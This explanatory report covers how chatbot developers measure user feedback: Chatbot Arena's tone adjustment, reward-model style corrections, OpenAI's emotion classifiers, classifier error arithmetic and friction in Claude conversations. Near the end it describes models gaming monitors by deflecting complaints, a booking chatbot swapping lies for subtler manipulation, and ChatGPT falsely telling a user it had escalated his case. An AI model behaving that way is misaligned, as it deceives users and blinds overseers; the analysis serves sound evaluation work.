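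Live training is becoming easier to copy. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes open-source software that turns accepted and rejected responses into rewards and sends updated weights back to a running agent. Cursor's more recent accounts emphasize simulated training more. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the May 2026 version's improvement to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods. In his talk, Robinson says that Cursor uses thumbs ratings and comments to identify weaknesses, then builds tests and training problems around them. For one kind of problem, Cursor deletes a feature from a working program and rewards the model when the program's tests pass again. If Cursor misreads users' feedback, it may train on the wrong problems, but it does not directly reward the responses users liked.

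## Adjusting votes for tone on Chatbot Arena

Cursor fixed its faulty rewards by changing what it counted. The operators of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, tried a statistical correction instead in April 2025. They estimated how much a cheerful tone raises an answer's chance of winning a vote and removed that effect from the models' ratings. The ratings are a public ranking, not a reward, but developers tune models to rank well and could correct a reward model the same way.

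### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names are revealed count. The organisation behind the site, previously called LMSYS and then LMArena, is now called Arena. By June 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

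To turn votes into ratings, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies Meta's helpfulness score. Each language model has a strength β, and model A beats model B with probability

σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If model A's strength is 0.4 higher than model B's, A should win about 60% of the time. The site's software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

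Both answers in a Chatbot Arena vote respond to the same prompt, so a model can't get a higher rating just by appearing in friendlier conversations, as it could with heart reactions. Its answers can still gain votes through their presentation.

### Adding tone to the formula

The site had been adjusting for length and formatting since August 2024, using a method that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. For each feature, they divide the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. A 20-token gap therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02).

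LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds each answer's emoji count and tone to the factors it corrects for. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the conversation and rates the chatbot's tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Its instructions are to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject is happy or sad.

With only two tones, the formula would be

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ(t_A − t_B)),

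where t is 1 for a warm answer and 0 for a neutral one, and γ is the effect of warmth. The actual version has a separate γ for each of the five tones and for each of the other features.

Suppose that A is always warm, B is always neutral, and A wins 60% of their contests. Without the tone term, A's estimated strength would be 0.4 higher than B's. If γ is 0.3, based on votes on other models, A's lead in strength is only 0.1, so A would win about 52.5% of the time if both used the same tone. The estimate of γ must come from models whose tone varies between answers. If every model always used a single tone, it would be impossible to separate the effect of tone from the models' strengths, even with unlimited votes.

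### How much tone seemed to matter

LMArena published how often answers in each tone beat answers in the others:

| Tone of answer | Against negative | Against neutral | Against positive | Against very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |
| Positive | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Neutral | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Negative | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Very negative | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |

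After the adjustment for style and tone, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Anthropic's more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that this reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where users reward a chatbot for being rude. Some very negative answers may also win because they are correct. In one of the site's own examples of a very negative tone, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. A politer answer that accepted the premise would be wrong.

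The 64% figure for very positive against neutral answers probably overstates the effect of tone, because it doesn't account for which models wrote the answers or how long they were. The regression accounts for both, and its tone coefficients are small, at 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, compared with 0.238 for length. If each tone is coded as 1 or 0, changing an answer from neutral to very positive would raise its chance of winning an even contest from 50% to only 51.4%. The site normalises its features so that their coefficients can be compared, which may make the tone effect look smaller than it is, but an effect three times as large would still raise that chance to only 54%.

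Emojis had almost no effect (−0.004). When LMArena left length and formatting out of the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose to 0.042, which suggests that enthusiastic answers also tended to be longer or more heavily formatted.

A small effect would fit the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which agreement raised quality ratings but a warmer tone made no significant difference. The Arena regression has no term for agreement, so it would not correct for any votes an answer gained by calmly endorsing a user's mistaken belief.

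### When warmer answers are also better

LMArena acknowledges that its data are observational and that answers with a positive tone may also be better answers. In its example of a negative tone, a user asks how many sisters Sally has if each of her three brothers has two sisters. The chatbot says the user didn't need to specify that Sally is a girl, then answers seven, when the correct answer is one. Someone who voted against this response may have disliked the rudeness, the wrong answer or both.

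If warm answers also tend to be better, adjusting for tone can remove real differences in quality. Suppose voters care only about whether an answer is right, and choose at random when both answers are right or both are wrong. Across the site, warm answers are right 80% of the time and neutral ones 60%, perhaps because models sound more cheerful when their answers are right. When a warm answer is paired with a neutral one, only the warm answer is right 32% of the time, and both are right or both are wrong 56% of the time. The warm answer wins all of the first group and half of the second, or 32% + 28% = 60% of votes.

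The regression would estimate γ at about 0.4, even though no voter cares about tone. Suppose one model is always warm and right 80% of the time, and another is always neutral and right 60% of the time. The first leads by 0.4 because it is right more often, but the correction subtracts that whole lead and rates the two models as equal.

A rival leaderboard may have this problem with waiting time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar regression that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Users seemed to prefer slower answers. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a wait with careful thought, but that something it didn't measure could also explain the pattern. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh. Reasoning versions of Claude did better than the ordinary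 ones on difficult prompts, so the adjustment may have removed at least some credit for better answers.

A randomised experiment would avoid this confusion. The site could rewrite an answer in two tones, keep the content fixed and show each voter one version at random. In their work on style, Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomised trials on length and formatting.

### When the tone labels are wrong

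Labelling errors have the opposite effect, because they leave part of the bias in place. LMArena gives no error rate for Gemini's labels. Suppose warm answers beat equally good neutral ones 60% of the time, so the true γ is 0.4. Suppose also that the two tones are equally common and Gemini mislabels 20% of each.

When Gemini labels one answer warm and the other neutral, both labels are right 64% of the time, one is wrong 32% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. If one label is wrong, the answers actually have the same tone and each wins half the votes. The answer labelled warm therefore wins

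0.64 × 60% + 0.32 × 50% + 0.04 × 40% = 56%

of the time, which gives an estimated γ of about 0.24.

The labels also understate how much models differ in tone. Gemini would label 80% of an always-warm model's answers as warm, and 20% of an always-neutral model's, a difference of 0.6 when the true difference is 1. Multiplying 0.6 by the estimated γ of 0.24 gives a correction of about 0.14, which removes only about 36% of the warm model's undeserved lead of 0.4. The factor 1 − a − b from the formula for expected reward, here 0.6, shrinks both the estimated γ and the measured difference in tone.

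Label errors can thus make the correction too small, while a link between warmth and quality can make it too large, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to human voters and that differed from the one it released for download. Chatbot Arena said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the public version to the ranking and changed its policies.

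The problem was not visible in the votes alone. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* shows an unadjusted ranking of votes cast between April and July 2025 in which the experimental version was still in the top ten, slightly above Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Correcting for tone lowered its position, but such a correction covers only the features someone has chosen to measure, while a developer who tunes a model on votes can benefit from anything voters like.

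### What the site uses in 2026

Arena still adjusts for length and formatting, but the tone correction doesn't seem to have become part of the standard ranking. In April 2025, LMArena said it would soon add the tone correction to every category. The dataset it released that July, described in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, included only formatting and token counts for style adjustment. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which runs from July 2025 to October 2026, has no entry that adds tone.

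In May 2026, the site added a term to the regression for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left, and another for an advantage that models had when an earlier answer in the conversation came from the same company. Adjusting for position is much safer than adjusting for tone, because an answer's position can't be related to its quality if the site assigns sides at random.

In July 2026, Arena argued that the deeper worry about style is that good presentation hides errors, and that rewarding style isn't wrong in itself. To address this more directly, it introduced an optional ranking in which software extracts factual claims from answers and search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. The combined rating gives these comparisons a weight of 25% and votes a weight of 75%.

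A model that is both warm and accurate loses nothing under this system. Ratings based on facts were only weakly correlated with ratings based on votes, so the fact check adds information that votes mostly lack. But it can't detect undeserved praise for a user's poem, since such praise contains no claim to look up. About a quarter of the contests between text answers had no checkable claims in either answer.

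### Style corrections in reward models

Arena also trains a reward model on millions of its votes to rate new models before people have voted on them. A reward model that predicts votes well will also learn voters' taste in style unless something removes it. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to give a reward model a strong preference for a format.

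In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for presentation by identifying the features inside reward models that respond to it and suppressing them when the models scored answers. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points on test pairs where the worse answer had the fancier formatting. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) instead changed how a reward model learns. This had a smaller effect, reducing the correlation between length and reward from 0.533 to 0.468, though that was still the lowest correlation among the methods compared.

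These corrections mostly target length and formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) comes closest to correcting for tone, since the number of exclamation marks is one of the biases it tries to remove.

A less biased reward model can also score worse on a test that rewards style. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained preference models on up to 15 million pairs of forum answers and found that the models became more neutral about style as they grew. This lowered their scores on some tests of subjective preference, a category that included Chatbot Arena votes.

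Good test scores don't guarantee that a correction will work in training either. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted a penalty for each token:

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

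The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Scores on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have considered the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, which makes answers sound more certain.

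They also tested a published method that adjusts reward scores for length. Across all prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models tended to score shorter ones higher after the adjustment. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so the near-zero overall figure was misleading.

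A penalty for warmth could have similar side effects. A model that can no longer gain reward by sounding enthusiastic may instead gain it by agreeing with the user in a neutral tone, which a tone classifier would miss. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or choose among its answers, then measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough of this evidence to show that it had removed one bias without creating or strengthening another.

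## Monitoring emotion and dissatisfaction in ChatGPT conversations

Labelling errors weakened the correction for tone on Chatbot Arena. A monitor tracks the share of conversations that gets each label, so labelling errors directly change the rates it reports. Checking the labels by hand is difficult because companies often protect privacy by keeping their staff from reading conversations.

### How OpenAI's classifiers label conversations

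In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional attachment without anyone reading them. They wrote 25 questions and had a language model answer each with yes, no or unsure.

Five broad classifiers look for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, self-doubt, compulsive use or dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 look for narrower behaviours, such as the user speaking affectionately to the chatbot or the chatbot calling the user "honey" or "sweetie". The program runs a narrow classifier only if a related broad one returns a yes, and otherwise assumes the answer is no. This saves computing because most conversations contain little emotion, but the narrow classifiers miss whatever the broad ones miss. If the broad classifiers pass on 80% of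 the conversations with affectionate language and the narrow one recognises 80% of those, together they find 64%.

On the public product, the model classified each conversation as a whole. In a separate trial, it applied the narrow questions to one message at a time, and a single yes flagged the whole conversation. This makes longer conversations more likely to get a wrong flag. If each message has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of five-message conversations get a wrong flag, compared with 39% of 50-message conversations. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and include an analysis that adjusts for it.

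### Comparing the labels with users' own reports

The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples. They treat the results as describing broad patterns, not as precise labels for individual conversations.

They also compared the labels with survey answers from about 400 users who talked to ChatGPT mostly in English. Users who considered ChatGPT a friend more often triggered the broad classifiers and the narrow ones for affection and seeking support. The labels therefore partly match how users describe their relationship with ChatGPT, at least among those willing to answer a pop-up survey.

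This comparison can't show how often a classifier is wrong. Suppose one classifier flags 20% of conversations by users who consider ChatGPT a friend and 10% of everyone else's, while another flags 2% and 1%. Both match the survey equally well, but their estimates of how common attachment is differ tenfold.

In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with randomly assigned voice or text settings and kinds of topics. By the end, the heaviest users reported more emotional dependence and less contact with other people, and the classifiers flagged their conversations more often. People who were lonelier at the start also had more flags. But Phang and colleagues found no such pattern for people who started with more emotional dependence or problematic use, although two of the five broad classifiers are meant to detect these. This is better evidence that the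 classifiers detect loneliness than that they detect dependence.

The trial also shows that accurate labels can lead to a wrong conclusion about cause. On the public product, most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations, probably because people looking for an emotional connection chose voice. When the researchers randomly assigned people to text or one of two voice settings, they found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations, and the classifiers for the chatbot's messages flagged text more often than either voice setting.

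Averages can also hide the users a monitor is meant to find, as happened with the gameable users in the therapy experiment. Among about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never triggered a given classifier, while a few triggered some classifiers in more than half of their conversations.

### One user's month with ChatGPT

OpenAI published the prompts for its emotion classifiers, so outsiders can run them on other conversations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, used them to study one extreme case in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). With permission, he analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, the chatbot had convinced Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages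 to him.

A satisfaction classifier might have missed this, since Brooks presumably found the conversation rewarding until he stopped believing it. Classifiers applied to the chatbot's messages don't depend on the user noticing a problem. But Adler chose the case because it had gone badly, so it can't show how often the same tools flag conversations that are friendly but harmless.

Flags also help only if someone acts on them. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him that it had sent the conversation for human review, which it cannot do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. The team later suggested giving a thumbs-down to problematic responses, although he had already described the problem in far more detail than a thumbs-down could.

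### How classifier errors distort a rate

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of dissatisfied conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged. In these terms, the correction for satisfaction classifiers becomes

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a classifier flags 8% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is then

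(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 5.5%.

Out of 1,000 conversations, the classifier flags about 33 of the 55 dissatisfied ones and 47 of the others. Most of its flags are wrong, but its estimate of the dissatisfaction rate is only 2.5 percentage points too high because the dissatisfied conversations it misses offset some of the false alarms.

Now suppose that specificity falls to 0.93 while users' dissatisfaction stays the same. The classifier then flags about 9.9% of conversations. If the developer keeps using the old specificity, the correction makes the error worse. It estimates the true rate at 8.9%, so dissatisfaction seems to have risen by more than 60%.

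A significance test doesn't protect against this problem, because it accounts for random variation in which conversations the developer sampled but not for a change in the classifier's errors. With 10,000 conversations before the slip and 10,000 after, the rise from 8% to 9.9% is nearly five times its standard error, so it would almost always be statistically significant.

The correction also requires precise error rates. If a developer checks 100 satisfied conversations and the classifier gets 95 right, the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from about 0.89 to 0.98. If specificity is 0.98, a flagged rate of 8% implies that about 10% of conversations involve dissatisfied users. At 0.92 it implies that none do, and below that the formula gives a negative number. A developer can detect a badly broken classifier with a small set of examples, but needs a larger one to estimate a rare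 problem precisely.

### Combining machine labels with human ones

A developer can avoid relying on old error rates by having people label a small random sample of current conversations. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine such a sample with a much larger set of machine labels without assuming anything about the machine's errors.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight, λ. If 1 means dissatisfied and 0 means not, the estimate is

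λ × (machine's rate on the unlabelled conversations) + (human rate on the sample) − λ × (machine's rate on the sample).

Because the sample is random, the machine's rate should be the same on average in the sample as in the other conversations. The two terms with λ therefore cancel on average, which leaves the human rate. This is true for any fixed λ and any amount of machine bias, so a drop in specificity does not bias the estimate.

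Suppose the classifier whose specificity has slipped flags 9.9% of a million conversations. People label 1,000 others chosen at random and find 60 dissatisfied, and the classifier flags 115 of the same 1,000. The human labels alone give a rate of 6.0%. But the classifier flagged more of the sample than of the other conversations, which suggests that the sample happens to contain slightly too many dissatisfied users. With λ = 0.3, the estimate is

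0.3 × 9.9% + 6.0% − 0.3 × 11.5% ≈ 5.5%.

With λ = 1, the estimate would be 4.4%, which overcorrects because most of the classifier's flags are false alarms. The standard error is about 0.72 percentage points for the human labels alone, 0.66 with λ = 0.3 and 0.93 with λ = 1. Adding a million machine labels with a poorly chosen weight can thus make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone.

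Even with the best weight λ, the machine labels save only about 16% of the human labelling in this example. With plenty of machine labels and the best λ, the share saved is r², where r is the correlation between the machine and human labels, here about 0.4. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99 would save nearly 80%.

The method assumes the human labels are correct. If annotators mistake sarcastic thanks for real thanks, the estimate will include the same error, and even the experts in the frustration study often disagreed before they settled on a label. The sample also has to come from the conversations the developer wants to measure, not from last year's users or from people who chose to answer a survey. Rare problems require a large sample, because 1,000 conversations would contain only about one example of a problem that occurs in 0.1% of them.

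Having someone read the conversations may be the hardest requirement to meet. The ChatGPT study did not allow this for its platform data. Participants in the trial had consented to closer analysis, but they were paid volunteers following instructions, so their conversations weren't a random sample of ordinary use.

### Inferring satisfaction from search behaviour

Users can supply the labels themselves. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, studied AI overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. An unnamed search company showed users a pop-up asking them to rate their satisfaction with the overview from 1 to 5. The researchers collected 6,589 rated searches and tried to predict the ratings from what the users did.

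Search engines usually count a page as useful if someone clicks on it and stays for more than 30 seconds. After an AI overview, the same visit may mean that the overview left the question unanswered, or that it answered the question and made the user curious about something else.

The researchers' system, STaRS, uses a language model to interpret each action in context. Given the search, the overview and the text of any page the user opened, the model marks each action as a good, bad or neutral sign, then predicts the rating. The researchers trained it to predict ratings accurately and to agree with a stronger model about the most influential actions. This table shows the results on 1,318 searches that they kept out of training, with the last column calculated as r²:

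| Method | Correlation with users' ratings | Average error, in points | Ratings it could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule based on clicks and repeated searches | 0.18 | 1.45 | 3% |
| Rule based on time spent | 0.29 | 1.33 | 8% |
| LLM judge that sees only the search and overview | 0.37 | 1.43 | 14% |
| Decision trees using behaviour and a quality score | 0.41 | 1.23 | 16% |
| STaRS | 0.46 | 1.08 | 22% |

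STaRS did best, but its predictions were off by more than a point on a five-point scale. It could help a company learn more from a random set of ratings, but couldn't replace them. The ratings here came from people who chose to answer the pop-up, so even perfect predictions of them could misrepresent users who didn't.

Wang and colleagues also tested automatic scores for whether the overview was faithful to its sources, and these hardly correlated with satisfaction (0.03–0.08). Unless the automatic scores were very poor, a company that monitored only satisfaction would learn little about whether its overviews were accurate.

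### Friction in conversations with Claude

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger set of 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. The Stanford researchers wrote questions about the conversations, and Anthropic's analysis tool, Clio, had a language model answer them. The researchers had much less opportunity to check the model's labels because they received only grouped results. They report friction in 49.7% of the conversations.

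The researchers developed each question by comparing a Claude model's answers with their own on ten WildChat conversations. The answers matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers revised the questions until every answer matched. That agreement is weak evidence of accuracy on new conversations, because the questions were fitted to those ten. Even if the model answered ten new examples correctly, its error rate could still be about 26%.

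Another test, on 10,000 WildChat conversations, measured how evenly the model spread its answers over the possible labels. This can reveal a classifier that gives nearly everything the same label, as BERT did in the satisfaction experiments. But the test doesn't measure accuracy, because a classifier that assigned labels at random would get an almost perfect score. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check the labels on Claude's conversations, though they expect only a small number to be wrong.

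The 49.7% figure could therefore be far from the true rate. If sensitivity were 0.9 and specificity 0.7, the true rate would be 33%, and if those values were swapped, it would be 66%. Both pairs are hypothetical, but ten examples per question are too few to rule them out.

Friction also differs from dissatisfaction. The researchers counted anything that slowed the user down, including misunderstandings and repeated requests for clarification, and the outcome was often good. When users challenged Claude's reasoning, the classifier labelled the friction productive in 81.5% of cases. When they reworded a request after an image became unavailable, it labelled 40.4% of cases unproductive. A developer who trained a model to avoid all friction would penalise many conversations in which a user corrected an error and got a better answer. Some users also pressured Claude to get past a refusal, and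 removing that friction would mean refusing less.

### What swearing measures

Swearing seems like a clearer sign that something has gone wrong, and Claude Code's leaked code shows that Anthropic looks for it. The largest public count comes from a November 2026 report by the company Searchable. The Chinese-language news article *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) reports that Searchable analysed millions of anonymous messages that Americans sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude over a year. According to NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*, the report found that a third of users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot and that 19.1 of every 10,000 words were derogatory.

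The Claude study's classifier labelled only 0.9% of conversations rude. This needn't conflict with the earlier figure, which counts users over a year rather than conversations. If every conversation had an independent 0.9% chance of rudeness, someone with 45 conversations a year would have a one-in-three chance of being rude at least once, though real rudeness is surely less evenly spread. The 0.9% is also sensitive to small classification errors, since a classifier that wrongly labelled one in 111 polite conversations rude would produce that rate even if nobody was ever rude.

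Swearing often follows a failure. 葉 reports that 52% of hostile messages came after the chatbot ignored instructions, misunderstood the request, or gave a wrong or invented answer. Another 8% came after it refused a request, which is sometimes the right response, or lectured the user.

But looking for swearing misses nearly all of the trouble in conversations. Even if every rude conversation in the Claude study also contained friction, rudeness would identify only 1.8% of the conversations with friction. In the booking system, a word list similarly found only 1% of frustrated users. A lack of warmth doesn't indicate much either, because the classifier labelled 81.5% of Claude conversations blunt, meaning that the user gave short commands without softening.

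Swearing also depends on who is typing. Men used 33% more derogatory language than women, people aged 35 to 44 swore more than those aged 18 to 24, and the rate in Nevada was twice that in New Jersey. Differences in chatbot quality seem unlikely to explain the gap between states. The swearing rate could therefore change when a product gains users in one group, even if its quality stays the same. A Tidio survey described in TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* also found that people can be rude and polite in the same conversation. A simple count of swear words would also include enthusiastic praise that contains one.

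Counting derogatory words per 10,000 words can be misleading because the rate also depends on prompt length. If users start writing prompts twice as long but use the same number of derogatory words in each, the rate falls by half.

Searchable also found that chatbots fixed the problem 24% of the time when users were insulting and 35% of the time when they weren't. NEWStalk 870 concludes that politeness gets results, but people may be more insulting when the problem is harder. Suppose chatbots fix 40% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, whatever the user's tone. If 75% of the polite complaints and 20% of the insulting ones concern easy problems, the success rates are 35% and 24%.

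On 12 November 2026, an Anthropic policy came into force that forbids sustained and needless abuse of its models, giving users a new reason not to swear. Users may therefore swear less even if Claude makes as many mistakes as before. In that case, comparing the rate of swearing before and after that date would be a poor way to judge a new version.

### When a monitor becomes a target

A similar problem arises when a developer uses a monitor to choose between versions of a model. A version can have a low flagged rate because it satisfies more users or because the classifier misses more of their complaints. Choosing the version with the lowest rate favours both traits.

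Suppose that real differences in satisfaction make the flagged rate vary between versions with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, and that differences in classifier error add variation with a standard deviation of about one point. If the two are independent and normally distributed, on average only 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 20% of the chosen version's apparent advantage is real. The other 80% is classifier error, even though the monitor was informative before anyone used it to choose a version.

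Training on the monitor can do more damage, because it can create errors that none of the earlier versions had. A chatbot might learn to change the subject whenever a user seems annoyed, so that fewer users voice their complaints. If this lowers the classifier's sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.30 and leaves specificity at 0.95, the flagged rate falls from 8% to 6.4%. If analysts still correct the flagged rate using the old error rates, their estimate of dissatisfaction falls from 5.5% to 2.5%, although as many users are dissatisfied as before.

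Classifiers that read the chatbot's own messages are even easier to game. Phang and colleagues note that a chatbot with a more engaging personality may trigger these classifiers whatever the user does. Conversely, a model trained to avoid flags could stop calling users "sweetie" and still encourage them to depend on it. Something similar happened when Williams and colleagues used an LLM judge to filter their booking chatbot's training data. The chatbot replaced obvious lies with subtler manipulation.

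Human labels from a random sample can reveal the change if the developer keeps them out of training. In the example where sensitivity fell, the monitor reported 2.5%, but 1,000 human labels would give a rate of about 5.5% with a standard error of 0.7 points, so the gap would be easy to detect. But annotators can't label a problem that doesn't appear in the conversation. Annotators who saw only what the booking chatbot's users saw would also believe that the table was booked.
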